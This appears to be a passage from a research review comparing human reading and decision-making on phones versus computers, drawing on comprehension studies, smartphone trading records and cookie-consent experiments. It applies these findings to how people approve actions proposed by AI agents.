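In *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper*, Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues later combined 49 studies of tablets and e-readers and found a gap of about −0.11, roughly half as large as Delgado's. They also describe two recent experiments in which a time limit made no overall difference to the gap between tablets and paper. In one of them, though, children who were weak readers understood less on a tablet when they were short of time. The smaller gap may not apply to phones, which Salmerón and colleagues excluded.

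Some researchers have found no difference between reading on paper and on screens. Nibaudeau and Poirel (2026), in *Paper vs. screen*, cite several studies and meta-analyses that found no significant effect. Peras, Klemenčič Mirazchiyski and colleagues (2023), in *Digital versus Paper Reading*, found mixed results in 23 studies of readers aged 6 to 18, and *An investigation of the effects of different text formats* reports no difference among middle-school students. Paper probably has a small average advantage, but it is hardly large enough to justify printing an invoice before approving it.

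### Privacy policies on a small screen

The best-known evidence against phones comes from an experiment on privacy policies, which people routinely agree to. In *Evaluating the Readability of Privacy Policies in Mobile Environments*, Singh, Sumeeth and Miller (2011) tested 50 people on the policies of ten popular websites, including Facebook and Google. Participants used either a desktop-sized screen or an iPhone-sized one.

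Participants took a *Cloze test*, which removes words from a text at regular intervals and asks the reader to fill the gaps. An invented example is "We may share your ___ with companies that ___ advertising". The average score was 39.18% on the large screen and 18.93% on the small one (Nielsen and Budiu, *Tips for Writing Content For Mobile Users*). A text counts as easy to understand if readers score at least 60%, so people struggled with the policies on both screens.

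Nielsen and Budiu conclude that information is 108% harder to understand on a mobile screen. ODPHP, a US government health office, tells web writers that mobile content "can be twice as difficult for all users to digest". The experiment doesn't support either claim. Readers can fill some gaps from grammar alone, so a score half as high doesn't mean they understood half as much. Privacy policies are also much harder than most of what people read on a phone. Facebook's had 5,789 words at the time and required about a year of university education to understand.

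The age of the phones is another limitation. iPhones then had 3.5-inch screens, whereas many phones now have screens larger than 6 inches and show much more text at once. The penalty for reading the same policies on a current phone is probably smaller, but the experiment does not allow an estimate of the difference.

The Cloze test may also be unusually hard on small screens, because readers work out a missing word from the text around it, and a small screen shows less of that text. The test is therefore a reasonable model for approving a contract in which clause 9 depends on a definition in clause 2, but not for approving a single sentence that makes sense alone.

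### A larger test finds no penalty

Nielsen's own consulting firm, Nielsen Norman Group, got a very different result. Its *Reading Content on Mobile Devices* (2016) describes a test in which 276 people read articles on a phone or a computer and answered questions after each one. According to Ward, in *A reason to reconsider students' mobile reading*, the easier articles had about 400 words at an eighth-grade level and the harder ones about 990 words at a twelfth-grade level.

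Comprehension was about 3 percentage points higher on phones (95% confidence interval: 1 to 5 points). The firm considered this difference too small to matter. The researchers had expected comprehension to be worse on phones, and when their pretests showed no difference, they looked for flaws in the tests. The result also contradicted what Nielsen had told readers of his book, which makes it more believable, even though it comes from a company that sells advice on web design.

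Information Today's *Reading mobile content* reports that phone readers read the easy articles about as fast as computer readers did, but took longer over the hard ones. People may therefore be able to understand difficult text on a phone if they slow down. Participants who knew that questions were coming had a reason to slow down, whereas someone answering an approval prompt can press Allow at any point and get back to what she was doing.

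The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results conflict. The 2016 phones were newer, the articles were shorter and easier than privacy policies, and answering questions depends less on nearby words than filling gaps does. Information Today suggests that writers had also become better at preparing text for phones. If the difficulty of the text is the main reason, phones could be fine for reading news articles but still bad for reading contracts.

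### Newer experiments with phones

In *Reading on a smartphone affects sigh generation, brain activity, and comprehension* (Honma, Masaoka and colleagues, 2022), 34 Japanese university students each read a passage from one novel on a phone and a passage from another on paper, then answered ten questions about each passage. The researchers varied which passage went with which medium.

Students scored lower after reading on the phone than on paper, whichever passage they read. This conflicts with Delgado and colleagues' finding that people understand stories equally well on paper and screens, although few of the studies they combined used phones. Honma and colleagues didn't test reading on a computer, so their experiment can't show whether screen size mattered.

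The students also sighed less and had more activity in the front of the brain while reading on the phone. Honma and colleagues suggest that sighing relieves mental strain and that phones suppress it. They call the study exploratory, and its correlations can't establish that sighing less caused worse comprehension.

In *Don't Throw Away Your Notebook*, Han, Xie and Li (2024) randomly assigned 210 students at Peking University to use their own phone, their own laptop or paper. In two of the tasks, students had two minutes to memorise nine short sentences, all on one page or screen. They then saw each sentence again with a key part missing and tried to fill it in.

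Phone users remembered less than laptop users, by 0.37 standard deviations for sentences about daily life, such as someone finishing a book in a café, and by 0.39 for sentences about science. Both 95% confidence intervals ran from about 0.1 to 0.7. Laptop users remembered about as much as people who read on paper.

In a third task, students learned pairs of Swahili and Chinese words. Phone users and laptop users both did worse than students who used paper, and the difference between phones and laptops could have been due to chance. This makes it hard to reconcile the privacy-policy experiment with the test by Nielsen's firm by arguing that phones fall further behind computers as a task gets harder.

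Han and colleagues tested memory more than understanding, but someone looking at an approval prompt doesn't have to remember it unless she looks away to check something.

### Why people might understand less

Nielsen and Budiu attribute the difficulty of reading on a small screen to how little text is visible at once. Readers have to remember more of what they have already read or scroll back to it. Scrolling takes time, during which memory fades, and it takes attention away from the question they were trying to answer. They then have to find their place again.

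Suppose an agent's prompt quotes the user's rule, "summary totals only", and then describes six steps before naming the file to be sent. On a large monitor, the user may see the rule and the file name together. On a phone, the rule may have scrolled off the screen by the time she reaches the file name, so she has to remember the rule to check the file against it.

Scrolling is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Delgado's meta-analysis, the gap was larger when people had to scroll, but not significantly. Phone readers in the 2016 test understood 990-word articles as well as computer readers did, even though they presumably had to scroll. Han's phone users did worse even though all nine sentences were on one screen.

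Short lines don't seem to be harmful in themselves. In *Enhancing reading skills in at-risk students*, 120 students read printed texts in a normal layout and a narrow one like a phone's. With the narrow layout, their average comprehension score rose from 1.3 to 1.8 out of 3, and they made about half as many reading errors. Because both layouts were on paper, the experiment tested the narrow column separately from the phone. These students read only 62 words a minute with the normal layout, so the benefit may not extend to fluent adults.

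Another explanation, the *shallowing hypothesis*, is that people use digital devices mostly for short bursts of browsing and, out of habit, slip into the same frame of mind when they read something serious. If so, phones should be especially bad for careful reading, because people use them for messages and social media all day.

Salmerón and colleagues review several predictions of this hypothesis, many of which have failed. The gap between screens and paper is no larger for questions that require inference than for questions about stated facts, although the hypothesis predicts that it would be. The few direct comparisons of tablets and e-readers found similar comprehension on both, although the hypothesis predicts a larger gap on tablets because e-readers have few distractions.

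It isn't clear whether people read faster on screens. Nibaudeau and Poirel cite research suggesting that people spend less time on a text when they read it on a screen, while Salmerón and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found they spend more. The students in Honma's study took about as long to read on a phone as on paper, but scored lower on the phone. A person can read slowly without thinking much about the text, so the time spent reading a prompt is an uncertain measure of care.

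Overconfidence could also matter, because people stop reading when they think they have understood. Delgado and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Ackerman and Lauterman in which students studied texts on paper or a computer and predicted their test scores. When time was short, computer readers overestimated their scores by more than paper readers did, and they scored lower. When students had as much time as they wanted, computer readers did no worse than paper readers. A hurried reviewer might think she has understood text on a screen when she hasn't, though the experiment doesn't show whether this mistake is more likely on a phone than on a computer.

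All of these effects are small compared with the effect of distraction. *Distractions in digital reading*, a meta-analysis, found that distractions lowered comprehension by a g of 0.61 on paper and 0.75 on computers, though the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Both figures are at least about three times the average gap between screens and paper. If the same holds for phones, a noisy street could reduce a person's comprehension of a prompt more than a small screen does.

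### Short and long approvals

A two-line prompt such as "Pay $2,000 to Northside Paper. Account ending 4417." fits on any phone without scrolling, and the bookkeeper is unlikely to misunderstand it. The experiments give little reason to think she would read it worse on a phone, apart from Han's finding that phone users remembered short sentences less well.

Checking a payment proposed by an AI can rely more on the user's memory on a phone than on a computer. On a computer, the user can put the approval prompt beside last year's invoice and compare the account numbers. On a phone, they may have to leave the prompt, open the invoice in another app and remember digits such as "4417" on the way. An app could avoid this by showing the old and new account numbers together. A phone might then be nearly as good as a computer for a two-line approval.

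Short prompts aren't always easy, however. The script for tidying customer files had only four lines, but one wrong indent made it dangerous. These experiments used ordinary sentences, articles and policies, so they don't directly show how well people read commands or code on a phone.

For a long approval, such as a twelve-step plan or a supplier contract, the privacy-policy experiment suggests a large loss of understanding and the 2016 test suggests none. It is safer to expect at least some loss when the parts of a long text depend on each other, and little when each part makes sense alone. A designer could give users less to remember by repeating the user's rule next to the action it applies to. Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen does something similar and might help more on a phone than on a computer, but they didn't compare devices.

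Even if people understand just as much on a phone, slower reading makes checking less worthwhile. Suppose a bill takes the bookkeeper 30 seconds to read at her desk and 40 seconds on her phone. If her pay, the fraud rate and the gain in detection stay the same, the break-even loss rises from $1,000 to about $1,333. For bills between those amounts, she should leave the prompt unanswered until she gets back to her desk, provided the payment can wait.

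## Share trades made on phones and on computers

People may make different decisions on a phone than on a computer, even if they understand a text equally well on both. Researchers can check this in bank records, because many investors trade on both devices. Kalda, Loos and colleagues (2021) found in *Smart(Phone) Investing?* that customers of two German banks bought riskier investments on their phones than on other devices, and that the small screen probably wasn't the reason.

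The banks introduced trading apps in 2010 and 2013. The records run to 2017 and cover about ten million transactions by roughly 150,000 investors. Over 18,000 of these investors used an app at least once, and they made about 15% of their trades that way.

In September 2026, the US National Bureau of Economic Research still listed the study by Kalda and colleagues as a working paper. The bureau circulates its working papers without peer review, and no journal appears to have published the study.

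### The same investor in the same month

People who took up the apps already differed from other customers. Before their first phone trade, they made about ten trades a month, compared with five for people who never used an app. They were also eight years younger on average, and 12% of their purchases were *lottery-type* assets, compared with 7%. These are cheap, volatile investments with a small chance of a very large gain, formally defined as having a below-median price and above-median volatility and skewness. A simple comparison of phone trades with other trades would therefore partly reflect differences between the two groups of people.

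To avoid this, Kalda and colleagues compared purchases by the same investor in the same month. Suppose an investor makes ten purchases on her computer in March, one of them lottery-type, and five on her phone, also with one lottery-type. The shares are 10% and 20%, so her phone purchases are 10 percentage points more likely to be lottery-type. The study combines many such differences by estimating β in

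outcome = β × phone + baseline for this investor in this month + error

where "phone" is 1 for a purchase on a phone and 0 for any other. An investor who used only one device that month tells us nothing about β.

The method controls for differences between people, such as age and wealth, and for changes in one person from month to month. It doesn't control for why a person uses a particular device for a particular trade. If an investor picks funds on her computer on Sundays but buys a fashionable share on her phone after a tip at lunch, her phone trades will look riskier even if the phone didn't influence her.

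Phone purchases were 5.6 percentage points more likely to be lottery-type, a 47% increase over the app users' earlier average of 12%. (The introduction to the July 2021 version gives the increase as 67%, which doesn't match its detailed results.) Phone purchases were also 8.7 points more likely to be *past winners*, assets with returns in the top tenth over the previous year.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which trades are compared. When Kalda and colleagues compared each investor's trades over the whole period instead of within a single month, the increase in lottery-type purchases was only 1.4 points. The monthly comparison controls for more, but it relies on investors who used both devices in the same month, who may not be typical.

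Investments bought on phones also did worse for the risk involved. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (return − return on a safe investment) ÷ volatility

The Sharpe ratio is an investment's return above that of a safe one, divided by its volatility. An investment that earns 8 percentage points more than a safe one, with a volatility of 20%, has a ratio of 0.4. Over the year after purchase, phone purchases had a ratio 0.14 lower than the same investor's other purchases that month, compared with an average of 0.39. Their returns relative to the market were also 0.6 percentage points lower, or about €24 on an average phone purchase of €4,000. Kalda and colleagues assumed that people held every purchase for a year, so these figures aren't the investors' actual profits and losses.

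### Whether investors just moved their risky trades

The investors may simply have used their phones for risky purchases they would have made anyway. If so, their purchases on other devices should have become safer once they had the app.

After an investor's first phone trade, purchases on other devices became slightly riskier, and those of lottery-type assets rose by 0.5 points. Andreas Hackethal, one of the researchers, called this "a long-term change in investment strategy" in a statement from his research institute, SAFE (*Trading via smartphone tempt people to gamble*, 2021). But investors chose when to start using the app. Someone who was becoming keener on risky shares might have downloaded it for that reason and bought riskier assets on every device.

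One of the banks launched its iPhone and Android apps at different times, which allowed a better test. An investor's brand of phone determined when she could start using the app, regardless of her mood about the stock market. Kalda and colleagues compared the two groups' purchases on other devices before and after each launch. The groups followed similar trends in the two years before launch. Afterwards, the researchers detected no change in five of the six measures, including volatility, lottery-type assets and past winners. The sixth, skewness, rose.

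If investors had only moved purchases between devices, and 15% of those purchases went to the phone, volatility on other devices should have fallen by about 1.1 points (15% of the 7.4-point gap between devices). The 95% confidence interval for the actual change runs from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of 0.5, so moving trades can't explain the whole gap. For lottery-type assets, the expected fall is about 0.8 points, and the interval, from a fall of 1.2 to a rise of 0.6, is too wide to rule out that investors had simply moved those purchases.

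If using a phone led people to buy riskier investments overall, it may have done so by letting them act on impulses that would have passed by the time they got home to a computer, rather than by making their judgment worse.

### Time of day and type of investment

The table shows how the gap between phones and other devices changes when the comparison also controls for the hour of the trade, the asset class (such as shares, funds or bonds), or both. Gaps are in percentage points.

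| Measure | Same investor and month | Also same hour | Also same asset class | Also both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | +7.4 | +2.5 | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| Lottery-type assets | +5.6 | +2.1 | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Past winners | +8.7 | +2.4 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| Past losers (bottom tenth) | +6.6 | +2.0 | +2.2 | +1.1 |

Much of the original gap arose because people bought different classes of asset on their phones. Within the same asset class and hour, they were no more likely to buy past winners on phones than on computers, although they still bought somewhat more volatile assets on phones. It is debatable whether the choice of asset class should count as an effect of the phone. An app may tempt someone to buy a share instead of a fund, or she may open the app because she has already decided to buy a share.

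The hour of the trade probably explains less than the table suggests. App users spread their phone trades over the day much as they did their other trades. Kalda and colleagues also knew the hour for only one bank, whose customers may have had a smaller gap to begin with. That bank's gap for lottery-type assets was 1.1 points while the exchanges were open and 2.8 points in the evening, both well below 5.6.

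Evening trades showed larger gaps on most measures. The gap in volatility was 2.7 points between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m., compared with 1.1 points during market hours. Kalda and colleagues suggest that people are more relaxed or tired in the evening and rely more on quick, intuitive thinking.

The exchanges are also closed in the evening, which might affect what people buy. The researchers therefore looked at trades between 8 and 9 a.m., when the exchanges are closed but people should be less tired. The gaps were mostly smaller than in the evening, as the tiredness explanation predicts. But the gap for volatility was 1.6 points, still larger than during market hours, and the gap for past winners was 4.2 points, compared with zero during market hours. Tiredness doesn't fully explain the gaps, and nobody measured how tired the investors were or where they were sitting.

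### What the app displayed and the size of the screen

Trading apps often list the day's biggest risers and fallers, which could push people towards volatile assets. When Kalda and colleagues excluded each day's 100 biggest risers and 100 biggest fallers, the gap between phone and computer trades for lottery-type assets only fell from 5.6 points to 5.4. The gap also appeared among mutual funds, which the apps didn't include in these lists.

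This is good evidence that the lists weren't the main cause. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the apps' design, because the researchers didn't know what either app looked like at launch. One app might have made funds hard to find, or needed fewer steps to place an order than the bank's website did.

Kalda and colleagues compared trades made on iPhones and iPads at one bank between 2010 and 2015 to test whether screen size mattered. If the small screen made people buy riskier assets, the effect should have been stronger on iPhones. Compared with their own trades on other devices, investors bought assets with volatility 1.9 points higher on both iPhones and iPads. They were also 2.4 points more likely to buy past winners on an iPhone and 4.3 points more likely on an iPad.

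The comparison between iPhones and iPads has weaker controls than the main one. Too few people traded on an iPhone, an iPad and another device in the same month, so the researchers compared each investor's trades over the whole period. When they stopped holding the investor constant, the increase in lottery-type assets was larger for iPhone trades (6.6 points against 3.2), but the increase in past winners was still larger for iPad trades.

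So the phone's effect need not come from its screen size, which fits the mixed evidence on whether people understand less on small screens. But iPads and iPhones both have touchscreens and apps, and people can use both on the sofa, so any of these could matter. The effect doesn't seem to come from novelty, because it stayed about the same for more than two years after people began trading on their phones.

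### A trading app with random features

The German investors chose their own devices and apps. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. The researchers instead assigned features of a trading app at random.

The researchers recruited 9,140 people in the UK through an online panel and gave each of them 10,000 "experimental pounds", worth 50p in real money. Participants divided the money among nine invented investments, three each of low, medium and high risk. For the next five minutes, they could keep trading or switch to another task that paid 1p for each short code they typed out correctly.

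Every investment had the same expected growth, and each trade after the first allocation cost a 2% fee, so further trading lowered returns on average. The best strategy was to invest everything at the start, leave it alone and type codes.

One group used a plain app. Each of the other four had one added feature:

- Push notifications appeared every 15 seconds, even during the typing task, with messages such as "Is it time to buy or sell?" They covered only medium- and high-risk investments.
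- A prize draw awarded points for buying, which raised the chance of winning £10. The draw was worth about 0.1p to each person.
- Prices flashed red or green as they moved.
- A leaderboard showed the traders with the highest returns.

People with the plain app made 13.6 trades on average. Notifications added 1.5 trades (11%) and the prize draw added 1.6 (12%). Flashing prices and the leaderboard had no significant effect on the number of trades.

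Notifications also raised the share of trades in high-risk investments by 3.5 percentage points, and the prize draw raised it by 2 points, each from a baseline of 36%. However, none of the features made final portfolios significantly riskier. People may have traded risky investments more often without holding more of them at the end. Returns didn't fall significantly either, though random price movements in a five-minute game would easily hide the cost of one or two extra trades.

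Notifications most clearly affected attention. People who received them typed 3.8 (25%) fewer codes, but didn't open the information about an investment's risk and past performance any more often. They opened it about 0.79 times per trade, compared with about 0.90 for people using the plain app. This ratio is only a rough guide to care, since people may have done much of their reading before the first allocation.

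About 39% of participants used a phone. After adjustments for age, income and other characteristics, phone users made an average of 1.4 fewer trades than people on computers, with about the same share in high-risk investments. They also opened the key information about as often (95% confidence interval from 0.4 fewer openings to 1.0 more, compared with an average of about 12). Participants chose their own device, so the comparison isn't randomised.

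The FCA later studied real trading records in *Playing the market*. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), returns were significantly worse among people whose apps had many of these features. The features could be the cause, or such apps could attract less successful investors.

### From trades to approvals

In both studies, investors decided for themselves what to buy, whereas a person approving an agent's action is reviewing a choice the agent has already made. A bookkeeper who takes more risks with her own money on a phone wouldn't necessarily be more willing to accept an agent's mistake on the same device.

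Riskier buying also isn't necessarily a sign of careless reading, because an investor can read everything about a volatile share, understand it and still want it. Her trade is intentional, unlike an order that a bank trader enters by mistake. No purchase in the German records was clearly right or wrong, so the study can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

The lower Sharpe ratio could indicate worse judgement, but much of the drop may reflect a taste for risk. If volatility rose from 22% to 29.4% and returns stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 0.39 to about 0.29, which is roughly 0.10 of the 0.14 drop. The lower returns are better evidence of poor choices, though the shortfall was small.

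The results give a reason to doubt that larger text or a larger screen would be enough to make people careful when approving actions on a phone. If people act more impulsively in the evening or away from a desk, a bookkeeper on her sofa could read "Pay $2,000 to Northside Paper" easily and still approve it too quickly. A delay before large payments might then help more than a better layout, but neither study tested a delay.

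The FCA's notifications are a less exact parallel because they contained nothing useful and were best ignored, whereas an agent's notification may mean that work has stopped until the user answers. Still, the experiment shows that a message can draw people away from another task and get them to act without looking at more information. An approval notification that shows only the action and an Allow button could do the same.

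AI companies could use the German study's method to compare how often the same user approves the same kind of request on a phone and on a computer, in the same month and at the same hour of the day. If users were just saving the hard requests for the computer, their refusal rate on the computer should rise once they get the phone app. A company that launched its iPhone and Android apps at different times could test for this.

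## Cookie banners and terms of service

People constantly answer consent requests on websites, and experiments on the design of these requests have involved far more people than experiments on AI approvals. Many of the requests concern *cookies*, small files that a website stores on a visitor's device. Some cookies remember what is in a shopping cart, while others let advertisers track a person across websites. European law requires consent for advertising cookies, so websites ask for it with a banner. In *SoK*, Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues (2023) reviewed 270 papers on internet privacy laws and found that researchers had studied the design of consent banners in depth. They warn against generalising specific results to other cultures, periods and legal systems.

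Some visitors don't mind being tracked, so accepting cookies isn't necessarily a mistake, as paying a forged invoice is. These studies therefore can't provide a detection rate, but they can measure how much people's answers change when the same question is shown on a different screen.

### Where the banner appears

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with a total of 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. The site rotated through versions of its cookie banner as new visitors arrived, which works much like random assignment.

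The first experiment tested one banner, with equally prominent Accept and Decline buttons, in six positions. When the banner was in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors clicked on it, compared with 9.6% when it was a thin bar at the bottom of the screen and 2.9% when it was a thin bar at the top. The bottom-left corner got the most clicks on both phones and computers.

Banners low on the screen probably got more responses because they covered the text people had come to read, while a bar at the top mostly hid the website's logo. Response rates by screen size fit this explanation. Only 5.5% of visitors with screens of at least 1,920 by 1,080 pixels responded to the banner, compared with 25.6% of those with smaller screens.

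More clicks didn't necessarily mean more thought. Visitors typically took four or five seconds to answer the simpler banners. Of the 61 people who clicked and then filled in a survey, 44 said they clicked because the banner distracted them from the website, and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. They could give several reasons, and very few visitors took the survey. Li and colleagues' interrupting alert helped people notice a misleading agent, but it appeared only when something was wrong, whereas people mostly seem to dismiss a banner that interrupts everyone.

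### Highlighted buttons and ticked boxes

The second experiment compared nine banners, all in the bottom-left corner, on 36,530 visitors. Two offered only an Accept option, as a plain link or a highlighted button. Others listed types of cookies, or the companies behind them, next to boxes that were empty or already ticked.

| What visitors did | Phones and tablets | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked Accept when it was a plain link | 39.2% | 21.1% |
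| Clicked Accept when it was highlighted | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked | About 30% | About 10% |
| Accepted everything when the boxes were empty | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Highlighting the button raised acceptance by a similar proportion on phones (30%) and computers (27%). The increase in percentage points was twice as large on phones (11.6 versus 5.8) because phone users also clicked more when the link was plain. Ticked boxes produced a wider gap between devices, roughly three to one, which may not have the same explanation. Visitors also chose their own devices, so phone users may have differed from computer users in other ways.

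Ticking the boxes in advance had by far the largest effect. A visitor who pressed Submit without changing anything accepted all the cookies if the boxes were ticked and refused them if the boxes were empty. About 4,000 people saw each version. On the banners that listed types of cookies, 0.16% of the 1,239 people who either accepted or refused everything when the boxes were empty accepted, compared with 83.55% of the 1,380 who did so when the boxes were ticked. If the two groups were similar, about five in six of these answers depended on whether the boxes were ticked in advance.

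The same pattern appears beyond the German shop. Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners, gave Utz and colleagues about three million records from 2,000 websites. Visitors accepted in 5.6% of cases when the boxes started empty and 98.8% when they started ticked. These records are weaker evidence than the experiment because each website had chosen its own banner.

Most visitors to the German website stayed for less than ten seconds, so they had little reason to study a banner. Someone choosing settings for an agent she will use for months might check a ticked box more carefully.

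### When "reject all" moves to a second screen

A website can also leave every box unticked but make refusing slower. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) tested this with 40 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension that added consent requests to the websites they visited. Each person responded to each of eight designs four times, giving 1,280 answers. The researchers had explained how the requests worked and told people to answer according to their own preferences.

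Some cookie consent requests showed "accept all" and "reject all" together, while others showed only "accept all" on the first page, so people had to open "more options" to refuse. Moving "reject all" off the first page raised acceptance by 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.9 to 29.0) when the request blocked the website, and by 23.1 points when it was a banner that people could ignore. In 93.1% of cases, people never went past the first page.

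Blocking the website had no detectable effect on the answers people gave, but it made them much less likely to ignore the request. They ignored the banners 106 times and the requests that blocked the website 28 times.

Extra detail on the first page made people accept less often. Listing the purposes for which websites wanted the data lowered acceptance by 8.8 points, and listing the companies lowered it by 20.0. Oddly, showing both lists lowered it by 11.9, less than the list of companies alone. Some of the company names were gibberish, so that list may have alarmed people more than it informed them. People made a specific selection from the lists in only 17 of the 1,280 answers. As with Hossain and colleagues' fuller approval screens, it is hard to tell how much of the increase in refusals came from better judgement rather than suspicion.

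A survey at the end provides the closest thing to an error rate. People saw a summary of their answers, and 11 of the 30 whose ratings Nouwens and colleagues report disagreed that the answers matched their ideal settings. Some felt that the requests had "forced them to accept", although they could have refused on the second page. The survey is better evidence of unwanted consent than the acceptance rate alone, though people may exaggerate their concern for privacy when a researcher asks.

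The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many came through a computer science mailing list, so they should have been better than most people at finding a hidden option. The design is also common. Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 popular UK websites that used consent requests from the leading suppliers, and only 12.6% let visitors refuse everything in as few clicks as it took to accept.

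### Closing the banner

Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, analysed about 25 million answers to cookie banners from the company illow.io on more than 6,000 websites. Two of the researchers worked for illow.io. The company changed its European banner several times, and the average refusal rate changed with it.

| Change to the banner | Refusal rate afterwards |
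|---|---|
| August 2022: adds a "Reject All" button | About 20% |
| December 2022: gives both buttons the same colour, adds an "X" that counts as refusal, moves the banner to the centre and blurs the page behind it | Over 70% |
| January to March 2023: removes the blurring and moves the banner to the bottom | About 55% |

In countries where refusing took more than one click, the refusal rate stayed below about 10%. The "Reject All" button by itself had only a modest effect. Most of the rise came in December, when the company made several changes at once, so it is impossible to tell from the records how much each contributed. Refusals jumped similarly in Brazil and Canada when this kind of banner appeared there months later, so a general change in attitudes is unlikely to explain the rise. Jha and colleagues conclude that people mainly wanted to get rid of the banner and clicked whatever removed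 it fastest.

The records leave out everyone who ignored the banner, so the later fall in the refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that people switched from refusing to accepting. Suppose 100 visitors all answer a banner that blurs the page behind it, and 70 refuse. Once they can see the page, 33 of those 70 ignore the banner. The records now contain 37 refusals and 30 acceptances, so the refusal rate has fallen from 70% to 55%.

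The same gap weakens a comparison between American states. In California and Utah, closing or ignoring the banner counted as acceptance, and 6.6% of recorded answers were refusals. In other states, visitors had to accept explicitly but needed several clicks to refuse, and 8.8% of recorded answers were refusals. Jha and colleagues regard the two systems as almost comparable in practice, but the default probably mattered more than these rates suggest, because ignoring the banner meant accepting cookies only in California and Utah.

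In Jha and colleagues' study, a pop-up in the bottom-left corner of a computer screen got more refusals than a bar along the bottom, probably because it was more annoying and people closed it. On phones, the position made no significant difference, because either banner covers a large part of the small screen and the two designs look nearly the same. Utz and colleagues found that position mattered on phones too, but the results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Utz and colleagues tested thin bars and banners at the top of the screen, and counted whether people clicked at all. Jha and colleagues compared two banners at the bottom and looked only at people who had answered.

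On the German website, phone users accepted more often than computer users when accepting was easy, but with illow.io's banner, Android users had high refusal rates, apparently because they closed it with the "X". A possible explanation for both results is that a request gets in the way more on a phone, so people clear it sooner, using whichever option the design makes easiest. If so, an approval prompt that fills a phone screen and has a large Allow button might get more approvals than the same prompt on a monitor, though neither study tested such a prompt.

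iPhone users refused cookies less often than Android users in every country that Jha and colleagues compared, perhaps because they trusted Apple to protect their privacy. People who opened a website inside another app, such as Instagram, also tended to refuse less often. They may have wanted to get back to what they were doing, but the records don't include their reasons.

### Agreeing to unread terms

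Only 0.22% of the visitors in illow.io's records opened either of the policies linked from the banner. In Utz and colleagues' third experiment, including a link to the privacy policy made no significant difference to how many people responded.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested whether people read the terms when they join a service. They asked 543 people to sign up for NameDrop, a social network they had invented. According to WTOP's *Social network requires giving up first-born; nobody notices* (2016), the participants were students who believed their university was helping to evaluate the network before its launch.

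Most participants (74%) used a "quick join" option to accept the privacy policy without opening it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, though they should have taken 15 to 17 minutes. Of all participants, 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the clauses under which NameDrop could share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency and they would give up their first-born child as payment.

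Displaying the text may have made people read somewhat more of it. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, which everybody saw, and about 19 seconds on the privacy policy, counting those who skipped it as spending no time. This is weak evidence because the two documents differed in length and content. Any extra reading didn't help much, since almost everyone still missed the clause about the child.

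Skipping the text was arguably sensible. Reading both documents would have taken 44 to 49 minutes, worth about $44 to $49 at the bookkeeper's $60 an hour, to join a free website. No court would enforce the clause about the child, and students had some reason to trust a project their university had introduced. The 98% figure is good evidence that people didn't read the text, but it doesn't show that they would be as careless with a contract for their house.

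Older adults do this as well as students. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* describes a later version of the experiment, in which most of the 500 participants, all aged 50 or over, accepted terms that could require them to give up a kidney.

This is a reason to doubt any safeguard in an agent's approval prompt that depends on people opening a link. If the account number on an invoice is on a second page, the bookkeeper can check it, but perhaps few people will open that page.

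### Three effects of a default

A default can change an answer in at least three ways, which the banner studies do not separate. Suppose an agent asks the bookkeeper to approve a payment and "Allow" is already selected.

A user may know that she can refuse an action but press Enter to approve it because the default saves her effort. Moving "reject all" to the second screen of a cookie banner is the clearest example, because participants in Nouwens and colleagues' study had been told how the requests worked and many still stopped at the first page. Putting Refuse next to Allow would remove most of this effect.

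Alternatively, she may think that the firm's software selected Allow because it had already checked the invoice. The default then acts as an *implied recommendation*, which can be useful if whoever set it knows more than she does and wants the same thing. Users of a coding agent have to judge this too when a company changes the agent's default. Making Refuse equally easy wouldn't help much here, because she isn't trying to save time.

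A highlighted Accept button can act as a recommendation without changing the number of clicks, but it is also easier to see, so Utz and colleagues' result can't isolate the effect of the recommendation. Their survey suggests that some people also think they have to accept. Of 94 people who said what they thought would happen if they declined, 28 expected to lose access to the website.

A user may also be typing something else when the prompt appears, press Enter and never learn what she approved. This is *acceptance without noticing*. Some of the visitors who submitted pre-ticked boxes probably did this, since half of those who answered such banners did so within about seven seconds. Others may have read the boxes quickly and not minded. Neither a recommendation nor an equally prominent Refuse button makes a difference to someone who hasn't noticed the prompt, so she needs one that a stray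 keypress can't answer.

A fairly simple experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could preselect Allow for some people and nothing for others, keeping the number of keypresses the same so that saved effort couldn't explain any difference. Asking people immediately afterwards what they had approved would identify those who hadn't noticed, and asking why they thought Allow had been preselected would show whether the others had taken it as advice.

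### What a refusal costs

People who refuse cookies can usually still read the page, but people who refuse an agent's action may lose the work that depended on it. For example, an invoice may stay unpaid, or the agent may stop halfway through a job that the user then has to finish. Some banners had high refusal rates because closing the banner counted as refusing and had no obvious downside, whereas with an agent, approving is usually the quickest way back to the task.

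People could therefore be more inclined to approve an agent's requests than to accept cookies. But the harm from a wrong approval can also be easier to notice. A website visitor may never learn what an advertiser did with her data, whereas a bookkeeper who sends $2,000 to a fraudster will probably find out. The bookkeeper has more reason to read the request, so pre-ticked boxes and highlighted buttons might influence her less than they influenced visitors to a shopping website.

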